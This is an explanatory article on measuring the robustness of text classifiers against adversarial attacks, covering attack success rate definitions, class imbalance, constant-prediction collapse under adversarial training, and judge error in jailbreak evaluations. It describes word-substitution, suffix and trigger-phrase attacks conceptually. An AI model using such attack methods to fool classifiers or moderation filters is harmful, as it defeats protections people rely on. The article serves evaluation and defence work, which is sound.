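# Evaluating adversarial defences: false results from label imbalance and degenerate predictions

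## Attack success rate and the argument from a low rate to robustness

A sequence classifier is a model that reads a sequence, usually a piece of text, and outputs one label from a fixed set. Examples include spam filters, sentiment models that sort film reviews into positive and negative, and moderation models that mark messages as harmful or harmless. A spammer who wants to get an advertisement past a filter may need to change only a few words. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier gives the wrong label. An attack is a procedure that searches for such inputs, and a defence is a change to the model or its training that is meant to stop the attack.

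Researchers usually judge a defence by the attack success rate, roughly the share of inputs on which the attack forces an error. A drop from 90% without the defence to 5% with it often means that the defence works, but the rate will also be close to zero if the classifier gives every text the same label, if nearly all the test texts come from a class whose predictions the attack can rarely change, or if the attack had no signal to guide its search. Rates close to 100% can be just as uninformative. The meaning of a rate depends on how the evaluator computed it and on some assumptions that often go unstated.

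### How attacks on text work

An attack success rate only makes sense relative to a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they know about the classifier and how many queries they may make. For images, the permitted change is typically a little noise that no human would notice. Text has no equivalent, because two different strings are visibly different. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for an open-source attack library, therefore groups text attacks by the kind of similarity they preserve. Some keep the text looking nearly the same, with only a few typos, and others try to keep its meaning.

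A word-substitution attack swaps words for near-synonyms until the label changes. A suffix attack appends a short string of tokens (words or fragments of words) to the unchanged text. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used suffixes of 10 and 25 tokens in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the library, divides attacks of this sort into four components. A goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded, for instance by making the label wrong. A transformation proposes edits, such as replacing a word with one of its neighbours in a table of word vectors. Constraints reject edits that change too much, such as those that alter a word's part of speech or move the sentence too far from its original meaning. The search method queries the classifier repeatedly and keeps the most promising edits. In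 the paper's example, a sentiment model rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but as negative with 100% confidence when "perfect" is replaced with "spotless".

The most common kind of defence, adversarial training, uses an attack to generate training data. In Morris and colleagues' version, the model first trains on clean text for some epochs. The attack then alters each training text, and the altered texts replace the originals. The attack regenerates them periodically as the model's weaknesses shift. To test a defence properly, an evaluator will also want an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of that defence.

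### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the success rate

Take a spam filter and a test set of 1,000 messages, of which 400 are spam and 600 are legitimate. The numbers are invented. A confusion matrix sets the true classes against the labels that the filter gives:

| True class | Labelled spam | Labelled legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Legitimate | 40 | 560 | 600 |

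Recall is the share of spam that the filter catches, 300 of 400, or 75%. Precision is the share of messages labelled spam that are spam, 300 of 340, or 88%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that the filter labels spam, 40 of 600, or 6.7%. Clean accuracy (A) is the share of all messages that the filter labels correctly, 860 of 1,000, or 86%.

Now run an attack. Let N be the number of test inputs, C the number that the classifier gets right before the attack, and F the number of those that the attack turns into errors. Clean accuracy is A = C/N. The attack success rate, unless stated otherwise, is S = F/C. Robust accuracy R is the share of all inputs on which the classifier is right both before and after the attack, so R = (C − F)/N. Taking C/N out as a factor gives

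R = (C/N)(1 − F/C) = A(1 − S),

and subtracting R from A gives

A − R = F/N = A·S.

TextAttack's documentation gives an example of a character-editing attack on a small recurrent network, run on 200 film reviews. The network classified 157 of them correctly, so A was 78.5%. TextAttack skips inputs that the model already gets wrong, so it attacked only those 157 and flipped 128, which makes S 81.5%. The attack failed on the other 29, which are 14.5% of the 200 reviews. This matches the formula, which gives 0.785 × (1 − 0.815) = 0.145.

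The identity holds only if R is computed over inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Some evaluators instead perturb every input and report accuracy on the perturbed texts, and the model may then classify a few texts correctly by luck that it had misclassified before. A and R must also come from the same texts. If an evaluator computes A on the full test set and then attacks a sample of a few hundred, the two sides of the identity will agree only approximately.

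The quantity A·S is called the boundary error in the theoretical literature. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split the robust error, 1 − R, into the natural error, 1 − A, and the boundary error, which is the probability that an input is classified correctly but is close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to carry it across. Since (1 − R) = (1 − A) + (A − R), the boundary error is A − R, or A·S.

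Zhang and colleagues define the boundary error over every perturbation that the threat model permits, but an experimental attack tries only some of them. The measured A·S is therefore a lower bound on the boundary error, and the measured R is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes any classifier look more robust than it is.

### A stable prediction need not be a correct one

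A sentiment model might label a glowing review as negative and keep that label whatever synonyms the attacker tries. Its prediction is stable but wrong. Whether this review counts for or against the model's robustness depends on the definition of an adversarial example, and *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three definitions in use. Here, h(x) and h(x′) are the model's labels for the original and altered texts, and c(x) and c(x′) are the true labels.

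- Prediction change: the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ h(x). The true label plays no part.
- Corrupted instance: the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x), so that the model's new label differs from the true label of the original.
- Error region: the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so that the model is wrong about the altered text as it now stands.

The negative review that the model misclassifies both before and after the edit is a success for the model under the prediction-change definition and a failure under the other two. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions differ when an edit changes the correct label. If an edit turns "a wonderful film" into "a dreadful film" and the model correctly switches from positive to negative, the attack succeeds under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Only the error-region definition counts it as a failed attack.

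Diochnos and colleagues showed that the definitions coincide if the model was right on the original inputs and small perturbations do not change the true label. They argued for using the error-region definition by default because only it guarantees a misclassification. That definition is hard to apply in practice because nobody has labelled the altered texts. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out this problem and settles for the corrupted-instance definition. Nearly all experiments on text in effect do the same, comparing the new prediction with the original text's stored label and relying on the constraints to keep that label correct.

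S as defined above leaves out the inputs that the model got wrong before the attack, so on the remaining inputs a prediction is wrong after the attack exactly when it has changed. Without this condition, a prediction can change from wrong to right, or be wrong without having changed. *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness* (2023), which studies a network that recognises body regions in CT scans, counts an attack as successful whenever added noise changes the predicted label, whether or not that label was correct before the attack. This made little difference there because the researchers had first confirmed that the network performed well on clean scans, but it would matter a great deal for a classifier with poor accuracy.

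The same mistake can appear in theoretical work. *THAT* (2021), which builds on Zhang and colleagues' decomposition, describes the boundary term as the probability that some nearby point receives a different label, without requiring that the original prediction be correct. Taken literally, this description would count a misclassified input near the boundary twice, as a natural error and as a boundary error, and the two terms would add up to more than the robust error.

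A constant classifier gives every input the same label, so it is a degenerate case of pure stability. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) defines prediction-change robustness as the expected perturbation needed to change the label, and limits the definition to non-constant classifiers, a restriction that experimental papers do not include.

### Three denominators, three rates

So far S has been a share of the inputs that the classifier labelled correctly, which is the most defensible choice and a common one. *SAIPAS* (2025), which covers attacks on target recognition in radar images, includes this condition in its formula, then computes the rate for each class and averages over the classes. But "attack success rate" can also refer to other quantities.

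Some papers divide the number of successful attacks by the total number of inputs. In *TextDecepter* (2020), the attack success rate is the accuracy on 1,000 test samples before the attack minus the accuracy after it. This difference is A − R, the boundary error. It can't exceed A, so a perfect attack on a classifier with 60% clean accuracy would score 60%.

For targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular label, a natural third denominator is the number of inputs whose true class is not the target. Li, Liu and colleagues used this denominator in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* to evaluate trigger phrases, which are a few words that the attacker can paste in front of any text to push it towards the target class. They selected test examples outside the target class and counted the share that the model assigned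 to the target class with the trigger added. They did not state that the model had to have classified those examples correctly beforehand.

Papers often don't make clear which version they use. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) defines the rate as the ratio of successful attacks to total attacks, and *GenFighter* (2024) defines it as the ratio of successfully perturbed texts to attempted texts. Neither definition specifies whether a text that the model misclassified before the attack counts as an attempt. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) defines the rate over all test examples in its background section, but over only the correctly classified ones in its experimental section.

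In the spam filter example, a word-substitution attack could flip 150 of the 300 spam messages the filter had caught and 22 of the 560 legitimate messages it had let through. These 172 flips would leave 688 of 1,000 messages correctly classified, a robust accuracy of 68.8%. For the targeted version, we assume that the spammer wants the label "legitimate" and that the 100 spam messages the filter had already missed stay missed.

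| Denominator | Inputs | Counted successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1,000 | 172 | 17.2% |
| Inputs classified correctly before the attack | 860 | 172 | 20.0% |
| Inputs whose true class is not the target (spam) | 400 | 250 | 62.5% |

All three rows use the same filter, messages and edits. The targeted rate is much higher, at 62.5%, for two reasons. First, it covers only spam, where this filter is weak. The class-wise attack success rate, which is S computed separately for each true class, is 50% for spam and about 4% for legitimate mail. Second, 100 of the 250 messages counted as successes were already misclassified before any edits, so the targeted rate would be 25% with no attack. Reports that give a targeted rate should also give its value without an attack.

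An evaluator also has to choose what to count when the attack produces several altered versions, or candidates, of each text. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a recent benchmark, reports two rates. The sample-level rate is the share of texts for which at least one candidate causes an error, and the candidate-level rate is the share of all candidates that cause one. Suppose the attack on the spam filter submits ten candidates for each of the 860 correctly classified messages, and exactly one works for each of the 172 messages that end up misclassified. The sample-level rate is 20% and the candidate-level rate is 2%. If an attacker can try all ten candidates, the sample-level rate is the relevant one.

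*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting attack success per example, counting an input as broken if any attack in the set breaks it. This avoids the unhelpful finding that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y. Comparing two defences this way still requires using the same threat model for both.

### What conditioning on correct inputs leaves out

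The argument for dividing by the number of correctly classified inputs is that it separates failures of robustness from failures of capability. Howe and colleagues argue that if a model was already wrong on the clean input, a mistake on the attacked version could reflect either one, and there is no way to know which. Meng and colleagues similarly argue that clean accuracy would otherwise confound the result. This seems right as far as it goes, because the errors a classifier makes without an attack should not make it look less robust.

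The drawback is that S carries no information about A, and a defence can lower S by lowering A. Morris and colleagues' experiment on adversarial training is a good example, though they did not present it as one. They trained a small recurrent network on 3,000 sentences from a sentiment dataset, once normally and once with adversarial training against TextFooler, a word-substitution attack. They reported accuracy under several attacks, including one that introduces typing errors. The success rates below are calculated from their accuracies using S = 1 − R/A.

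| Model and attack | A | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, word substitution | 77.3% | 2.2% | 97.1% |
| Adversarial training, word substitution | 61.9% | 29.6% | 52.1% |
| Normal training, typing errors | 77.3% | 59.0% | 23.7% |
| Adversarial training, typing errors | 61.9% | 52.6% | 15.0% |

Against word substitution the defence works as intended. S falls by nearly half, and the network is right under attack far more often than before. Against typing errors S also falls, by more than a third, and a paper that reported only S could claim that the robustness carries over to a new kind of attack. But R falls too, so a user facing the typing-error attack would get more correct answers from the undefended network. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 15 points, and a larger share of the texts that the network still got right then survived the attack, perhaps because those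 texts were easier.

Comparing S between models is also a problem because the denominators are different sets of texts. *DecisionRobust* states that its rates use "model-specific clean-correct samples", which is reasonable for describing one model. To compare two, the evaluator should at least report A and R alongside S, or restrict the comparison to texts that both models get right.

Conditioning also hides which class the correctly classified inputs come from. If a filter catches only 10 of 400 spam messages, S will contain just those 10 spam messages and hundreds of legitimate ones that the filter correctly passed.

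### Five premises between a low rate and a claim of robustness

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) states the usual inference that an attack's failure rate can serve as an estimate of the classifier's expected robustness. If the attack fails 97% of the time, the classifier is about 97% robust. This inference depends on at least five assumptions.

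1. The classifier separates the classes on clean inputs.
2. The class mix of the test set fits the claim.
3. Predictions on perturbed inputs still depend on the content of the text, in every class.
4. The attack had enough signal and enough budget to find adversarial examples if they exist.
5. Every counted success is a real failure of the classifier, and the attack caused it.

High accuracy on clean inputs doesn't show that a model can separate the classes. For example, a filter that never flags anything is 95% accurate on a test set where 95% of the mail is legitimate. Because papers routinely report clean accuracy, separation on clean inputs is the premise people are most likely to take for granted.

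S depends on the class mix because it is an average of the class-wise rates, weighted by each class's share of the correctly classified inputs. For the spam filter above, averaging 50% and 4% with weights of 300 and 560 gives 20%. A test set with less spam would give a lower rate for the same filter under the same attack. Whether that is a fault depends on the claim being made. S can support a claim about the average message in an inbox if the test set has the inbox's class mix. But a claim that the filter withstands spammers should rest on the rate for spam, since legitimate mail is mostly irrelevant to it.

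The premise about perturbed inputs is separate from the one about clean inputs, because a defence can leave ordinary text alone and treat altered text differently. For example, a spam filter might work normally on clean mail but label a message as spam whenever its wording looks odd. Attacks on spam would then always fail, and a test on spam alone would give an attack success rate of zero, even though the filter does not distinguish altered spam from altered legitimate mail.

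An attack can have a low success rate because it gets too little signal from the model or has too small a budget. The search methods in Morris and colleagues' library query the model and follow promising changes in its output. If the output barely moves until the label flips, these methods have little to guide them, even when many adversarial examples exist. Budget limits also matter. Meng and colleagues' attacks, for instance, stop once they have replaced a set maximum number of words, and Howe and colleagues found that success rates rise smoothly as an attack uses more computation. An attack that succeeds 3% of the time at one budget could therefore have a much higher success rate at ten times that budget.

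It is harder to guarantee that a successful attack is a real failure for text than for images. Howe and colleagues assume that their suffixes leave the true label unchanged. This holds by construction for two of their tasks, and they checked a random sample by hand for the others. Synonym swaps are riskier because a swap that the constraints allow can still turn praise into criticism or produce a sentence with no clear meaning. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) examined five standard text attacks, concluded that their reported success is exaggerated, and therefore proposed a different metric. *DecisionRobust* takes the simpler approach of reporting an additional, label-consistent rate. This rate has the same denominator but counts a successful candidate only if it also passes a check that its label still holds.

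When the premises fail, the rate can be biased in either direction. An attack that is too weak, or a classifier that ignores the text, can produce a low rate without robustness. False successes raise the rate, so they do not undermine a claim of robustness based on a single low rate, but they can make a comparison misleading. If 40 points of an undefended model's 60% are false successes and the defended model scores 30%, the whole improvement could come from a drop in false successes, with no drop in real ones.

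### The rate as an estimate of something

The premises fit into a more general account by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They examine when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared in jailbreaking, the practice of getting a generative model to comply with requests it ought to refuse. Their answer draws on statistics and on measurement theory from the social sciences, and most of it also applies to classifiers.

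Chouldechova and colleagues start from an analogy with a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years and 40% on the old one do, the new treatment did better among those patients. Anyone who calls it superior is also claiming that it would do better among patients outside the trial and that three-year survival is the right outcome to care about. An attack success rate is likewise an estimate, computed on particular inputs, of a population quantity, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability and write as α. Researchers who compare two rates want to compare two values of α.

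Defining α requires a probabilistic threat model with three parts: an ideal success criterion s, which correctly determines whether an attack succeeded; a distribution over the attacker's goals; and the conditions, meaning the attacker's resources, knowledge and constraints. An experiment approximates the distribution of goals with a finite set of test prompts, and s with a judge J, which may be a person, a rule or another model.

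Two rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two population quantities are worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of jailbreaks that scored one method on the best of 392 responses and the other on a single response, which is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Among classifiers, comparing one paper's A − R with another paper's S also fails this requirement, as does comparing a sample-level rate with a candidate-level one.

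The other requirement, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its own α. An unsuitable test set can undermine this. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from a well-known evaluation. They judged that complying would clearly violate the provider's policy for one prompt, that seven were borderline, and that two were plainly acceptable. A high success rate on such prompts is poor evidence that a system is unsafe.

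The judge is another threat, and here there is a formula. Let TPR be the share of true successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR the share of true failures that it counts as successes. If these error rates are the same for every input and the attack gets one attempt at each, the expected reported rate is

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same α of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected rates are 0.46 and 0.60. Solving for the judge's error rates gives a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The judge misses more successful attacks on the first system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second, so the second looks noticeably less safe only because of the judge's errors.

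This problem also affects classifiers, where the "judge" is just a comparison between the predicted label and the stored one. The stored label belongs to the original text, so when an edit changes the true label and the classifier correctly predicts the new one, the comparison wrongly records a success. In Diochnos and colleagues' terms, J uses the corrupted-instance definition, while s uses the error-region definition. Suppose that the attack truly succeeds on 5% of texts, and that the comparison catches all of these but also counts 10% of the rest as successes. The expected measured rate is 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95, or 14.5%, almost three times the true rate.

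Chouldechova and colleagues rightly worry more about validity than about sampling error. Sampling error is easy to estimate, and a larger sample reduces it. In the film-review example, 128 flips out of 157 give a 95% interval of about 75% to 88%. A larger sample does not correct a biased judge, a test set from the wrong population, or a population quantity that is a poor stand-in for the concept. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the last problem with a safety test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", which could be measured with perfect precision but would be useless. S has a milder form of this defect. For a constant classifier, S is exactly zero in any population where it is defined, and every sample will estimate that zero without error.

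## Constant predictions and zero attack success

An attack can't turn a constant classifier's correct prediction into a wrong one, because the prediction never changes. If a spam filter labels every message legitimate, editing a legitimate message doesn't change the filter's prediction, and a spammer has no reason to edit spam that already gets through.

The proof takes a few lines. Let h(x) = k for every input x, and let N_k be the number of test inputs whose true class is k. The classifier is right on exactly those inputs, so C = N_k. An attack replaces x with x′, but h(x′) is still k, which still matches the stored label. No correct input becomes an error, so F = 0, and

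S = F/C = 0/N_k = 0,

R = A(1 − 0) = A = N_k/N.

The constant classifier's robust accuracy is therefore the share of the test set that belongs to the class it predicts. The proof holds for any attack, including an adaptive one or one with unlimited queries and full access to the model. It requires at least one test input of class k, since otherwise S is 0/0, and it requires the evaluator to score against the stored label. Under the error-region definition, an attacker who rewrote a legitimate message into real spam would cause the constant filter to make an error, but experiments on text rarely score attacks that way.

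### A useless filter that wins on robustness

A test set might contain 950 legitimate messages (ham) and 50 spam messages. One filter always answers "ham". A second, working filter classifies 930 of the ham and 40 of the spam correctly, and an attack flips 97 of those 970 correct answers.

| Filter | Right before attack | Flipped | A | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "ham" | 950 | 0 | 95% | 0% | 95% |
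| Working filter | 970 | 97 | 97% | 10% | 87.3% |

The filter that catches no spam has a lower attack success rate and higher robust accuracy than the working filter, which is better only on clean accuracy, by two points.

If p is the share of the largest class, a classifier has a higher R than the constant answer only if A(1 − S) > p, or equivalently S < 1 − p/A. For the working filter, this limit is 1 − 0.95/0.97, or about 2.1%, so it must lose fewer than 20 of its 970 correct answers. With the same clean accuracy on a balanced test set, it could lose up to 48% of its correct answers and still have a higher R than the constant answer.

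### How adversarial training can end in one fixed answer

Nobody would deploy a constant filter on purpose, but adversarial training can produce one. The classic demonstration comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

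Here θ is the model's parameters, Δ is the set of permitted perturbations, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation that raises the current model's loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. The inner step used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image a little in the direction that raises the loss and moves it back whenever the perturbation leaves Δ.

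The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and let the attack change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest network had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters and a further layer of 64 units, and each larger network doubled these numbers. When trained against PGD, the small networks predicted one fixed digit for every image, although the same networks could classify digits accurately after ordinary training.

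*Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Kim and Wang, 2022) gives accuracies for the same family of networks. The last row below shows Mądry and colleagues' figures for the largest network.

| Filters | Units | Accuracy after ordinary training | Result of PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 32 | about 95% | collapse |
| 2 and 4 | 64 | about 97% | collapse |
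| 4 and 8 | 128 | over 99% | collapse |
| 32 and 64 | 1,024 | 99.2% | 98.8% clean, 89.3% under the strongest attack |

The network in the third row is large enough to exceed 99% accuracy, but too small to get every digit right along with all its permitted variations. Mądry and colleagues explain that a simple boundary may separate two sets of points, but separating the boxes drawn around those points can take a much more complicated one.

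When a network can't draw that boundary, the min-max objective can favour ignoring the input altogether. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. A network that gives each of ten digits a probability of 10% on every image has a loss of −ln 0.1, or 2.30, and no perturbation can raise it. Suppose a second network is perfect under attack on half the images, but the attack fools it on the other half, leaving the true digit with a probability of 1%. Its average loss is half of −ln 0.01, which is also 2.30. The two networks are equally good by the training objective, and any further confident mistake by the second would make the constant one better. A network of any size can produce the constant output, because it only has to ignore its input.

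Kim and Wang's experiments support the view that the objective causes the collapse. Their variant of adversarial training does not perturb images the network already misclassifies. For other images, it stops strengthening the perturbation before the probability of the true class falls below a chosen value, c. This prevents the attack from pushing a training image into a confident error. With this change, networks of every size they tried, including the three in the table, avoided collapse, except the smallest when c was zero.

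A model that is too simple can also fail without collapsing to a single answer. In a simulation with two equally common classes, Kim and Wang placed one class in two separate clusters and the other in a third cluster between them, slightly to one side. A curved boundary could have kept nearly all points safe from the attack, but they allowed only a straight line. The best straight line passed so close to the clusters that the attack could push 99.8% of points across it. During standard adversarial training, the line kept switching between two positions and never settled.

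### Large budgets and unequal classes

If the attack budget is too large, always predicting the same class can be optimal even for a model with unlimited capacity. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. Under this attack, the classifier is right only on images whose label matches the one it gives to grey. Its robust accuracy therefore can't exceed that label's share of the images, which a constant classifier already achieves. The same holds for text if the threat model lets the attacker replace every word. Kim and Wang argue similarly that, with two balanced classes, a constant function with 50% robust accuracy is close to the most robust classifier available once nearly every point can cross the boundary.

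If the classes are unequal, the drift towards the constant answer starts at much smaller budgets. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, worked out exactly how this happens for two classes with normally distributed features. The class means are +μ and −μ, each class has variance 1 in every direction, and π is the share of the positive class. Let q = ln((1 − π)/π), which is zero for balanced classes and grows as the positive class gets rarer. Without an attacker, the most accurate classifier answers "positive" when

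x·μ > q/2.

Against an attacker who can move x by a distance of up to ε, where ε is smaller than ‖μ‖ (the length of μ), the classifier with the highest robust accuracy answers "positive" when

x·μ(1 − ε/‖μ‖) > q/2.

This is the first rule with q replaced by q/(1 − ε/‖μ‖). The best robust classifier therefore behaves as if the classes were more imbalanced than they are, and this exaggeration grows without limit as ε approaches ‖μ‖. Dobriban and colleagues note that nontrivial classification is impossible beyond that point.

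To see the size of the effect, suppose a filter gives each message a single score. Ham scores are centred on −2 and spam scores on +2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and 5% of messages are spam. The rule then becomes a threshold at q/(2(2 − ε)), with q = ln 19 = 2.94. The table below shows four attacker budgets, each with the threshold that is optimal for it.

| ε | Threshold | Spam caught, no attack | Spam caught under attack | A | R | S |
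|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.47 | 70.1% | 31.8% | 98.5% | 96.0% | 2.6% |
| 1.5 | 2.94 | 17.2% | 0.7% | 95.9% | 95.0% | 0.9% |
| 1.8 | 7.36 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.0% |

From the second row to the last, the attack success rate falls from 2.6% to zero even though the attacker gets stronger. Each row is the classifier with the highest possible robust accuracy for its budget, so failed training does not explain the drop. With equal numbers of ham and spam, the threshold would stay at zero for every budget below 2, and at ε = 1.8 the filter would still catch 97.7% of unattacked spam.

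Without an attacker, imbalance makes the task easier, and clean accuracy is 99.2%, compared with 97.7% for balanced classes. At ε = 1.5, the imbalanced filter's clean accuracy is only 95.9%, while the balanced filter's is still 97.7%. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) describes this reversal for slight imbalances in a similar model, but only conjectures how large ε must be for it to occur.

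Cross-entropy loss is similarly low for constant predictions on unequal classes. A filter that gives every message a 95% probability of being ham has an average loss of 0.20, compared with 0.69 for the equivalent filter on balanced classes. A working filter has a loss above 0.20 if the attack lowers the probability it assigns to the true class to 1% on more than about 4.3% of messages, even if it is perfect on the rest.

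### Language-model classifiers

It is less clear whether this happens to language models in practice, but Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) report a collapse in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models with 110 and 125 million parameters, to recognise toxic comments, using two datasets. Jigsaw consists of human-written comments, and 583 of the 7,400 in the attacked sample (7.9%) were toxic. ToxiGen consists of machine-generated statements, about half of them toxic. Furniturewala and Zubiaga then applied adversarial training that perturbs the model's internal representation of the words, and after each pass through the data they measured accuracy on texts altered by a word-substitution attack.

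On Jigsaw, BERT's accuracy on the altered texts rose to 42.7% after three passes, then fell to 10.9% after the fourth. RoBERTa's fell from 69.0% after the first pass to 12.4% after the second. Clean accuracy stayed between about 93% and 95% throughout, so it gave no sign of the collapse. Nothing similar happened on ToxiGen. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the collapse to the Jigsaw models' heavy dependence on a single component, which they say makes the training unstable.

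These models did not collapse into a constant answer, however. Against BERT, the attack succeeded on 5,026 comments, of which at most 583 were toxic. A classifier that always answered "non-toxic" would have been right on at least 88% of them. The model was right on only 10.9% of such texts, so it was still changing its answers under attack, which is a real loss of robustness.

The same arithmetic is awkward for the defences that worked. The best result for BERT on altered Jigsaw texts was 66.0%, which is well below what the constant answer would score. For RoBERTa, with 2,415 successful attacks, the constant answer would score at least 76%, and the best defence reached 73.1%. That defence involved no retraining. Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off the two attention heads (components that pass information between words) that contributed most to the attack's success. They also measured the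 effect of this on test sets with different shares of toxic comments. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, the changes in percentage points were:

| Toxic share of test set | Gain on attacked texts | Loss on clean texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.1 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 67.6 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 48.6 | 19.5 |
| 70% | 29.6 | 27.9 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 36.9 |

In every row the gain is between 96% and 99% of the non-toxic share, as one would expect if switching off the heads corrected nearly all of the attacked non-toxic comments and almost none of the attacked toxic ones. The losses on clean text imply that the model lost about 41 points of accuracy on unaltered toxic comments. Furniturewala and Zubiaga take the sweep as confirmation that the heads are "selective toxic-class detectors", which seems right. But switching off a toxicity detector moves a model towards always answering "non-toxic". On a test set that is 92%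 non-toxic, this looks like a strong defence that lowers clean accuracy by about half a point.

Howe and colleagues, by contrast, built classifiers from pretrained language models. Even the smallest, with only 7.6 million parameters, was accurate on most tasks before any attack. After a small amount of adversarial training, extra computation still raised the success rate of their suffix attack. Against a constant classifier, the success rate would have stayed at zero however much computation the attacker used, so those models had not collapsed. Pretraining plausibly protects against the kind of failure that Mądry and colleagues saw, since the model starts with useful features, but neither experiment tests this.

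### Whether clean accuracy already exposes the problem

Papers report clean accuracy next to the attack success rate, and on balanced data this is enough to expose a collapsed network. A collapsed MNIST network classifies only about one digit in ten correctly, so no reader would mistake it for the network with 98.8% clean accuracy, even though its attack success rate of zero is better than the other network's rate of about 10%.

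When one class dominates, clean accuracy is much less useful for detecting a model that always predicts that class. Before any defence, Furniturewala and Zubiaga's two Jigsaw models scored 78% and 80% on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, nearly 30 points above a classifier that always predicts non-toxic. At the natural 7.9% toxic share, the same models scored about 94% to 95%, only two or three points above the 92% that such a classifier scores.

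A gap that small won't alarm readers, because defences usually reduce clean accuracy somewhat. If a paper on spam filtering reported that its defence lowered accuracy from 97% to 95% and the attack success rate from 10% to zero, many readers would consider that a good trade-off. Clean accuracy can even rank models in the wrong order. The Jigsaw models trained on a mixture of clean and attacked texts had clean accuracies of 89% and 84%, both below the 92% of a classifier that never flags a comment. Readers can detect this only if the paper also reports the share of the largest class.

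### Whether a constant classifier is in fact robust

One could also accept the numbers and deny that they are misleading. No attack changes the constant filter's predictions, and it labels 95% of messages correctly while under attack. If robustness means stability, the constant filter is as robust as a classifier can be.

The constant filter's robust accuracy of 95% is also correct as an average over all messages. If an operator expects the attack to hit all mail, counts every error equally and receives the same mix of mail, switching the working filter off would reduce errors. The constant filter is more accurate even if only spammers attack and they always succeed. The working filter would then get 930 messages right, 20 fewer than the constant filter, because it wrongly blocks 20 legitimate ones.

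But people run spam filters to catch spam, and they seldom regard a missed scam and a misfiled newsletter as equally bad. The constant filter catches none of the 50 spam messages, with or without an attack, so its robust accuracy on spam is zero. The working filter also has zero robust accuracy on spam under the same worst-case attack, but it catches 40 of the 50 messages when spammers don't edit them. Averaging the robust accuracies of the two classes would give the constant filter 50%, the same as a coin toss.

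Reporting the attack success rate for spam alone can still give a false result. The constant filter classifies no spam correctly even before the attack, so its rate on spam is 0/0, and evaluation code that stores an undefined rate as zero will list the filter as perfectly robust on spam.

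## Label imbalance and the headline rate

A constant filter is an extreme case, but a filter that works can also owe a low attack success rate to one class.

### The overall rate as a weighted mean

Let C_c be the number of inputs of class c that the classifier gets right before the attack, and F_c the number of those that the attack flips. The class-wise attack success rate is S_c = F_c/C_c. Summing the flips over the classes gives

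S = F/C = Σ F_c/C = Σ (C_c/C)(F_c/C_c) = Σ w_c S_c,

where w_c = C_c/C is class c's share of the correctly classified inputs.

The working filter correctly classifies 930 of the 950 ham messages and 40 of the 50 spam messages in the test set. Suppose an attack flips 1% of the ham and 90% of the spam.

| Class | Correct before attack | Weight | Class-wise rate | Expected flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
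| Ham | 930 | 95.9% | 1% | 9.3 |
| Spam | 40 | 4.1% | 90% | 36 |
| Both | 970 | 100% | 4.7% | 45.3 |

The attacker only wants spam to pass, and 46 of the 50 spam messages now do. The attack flipped 36 of them, and the filter was already missing the other 10 before the attack. The headline rate is still only 4.7%.

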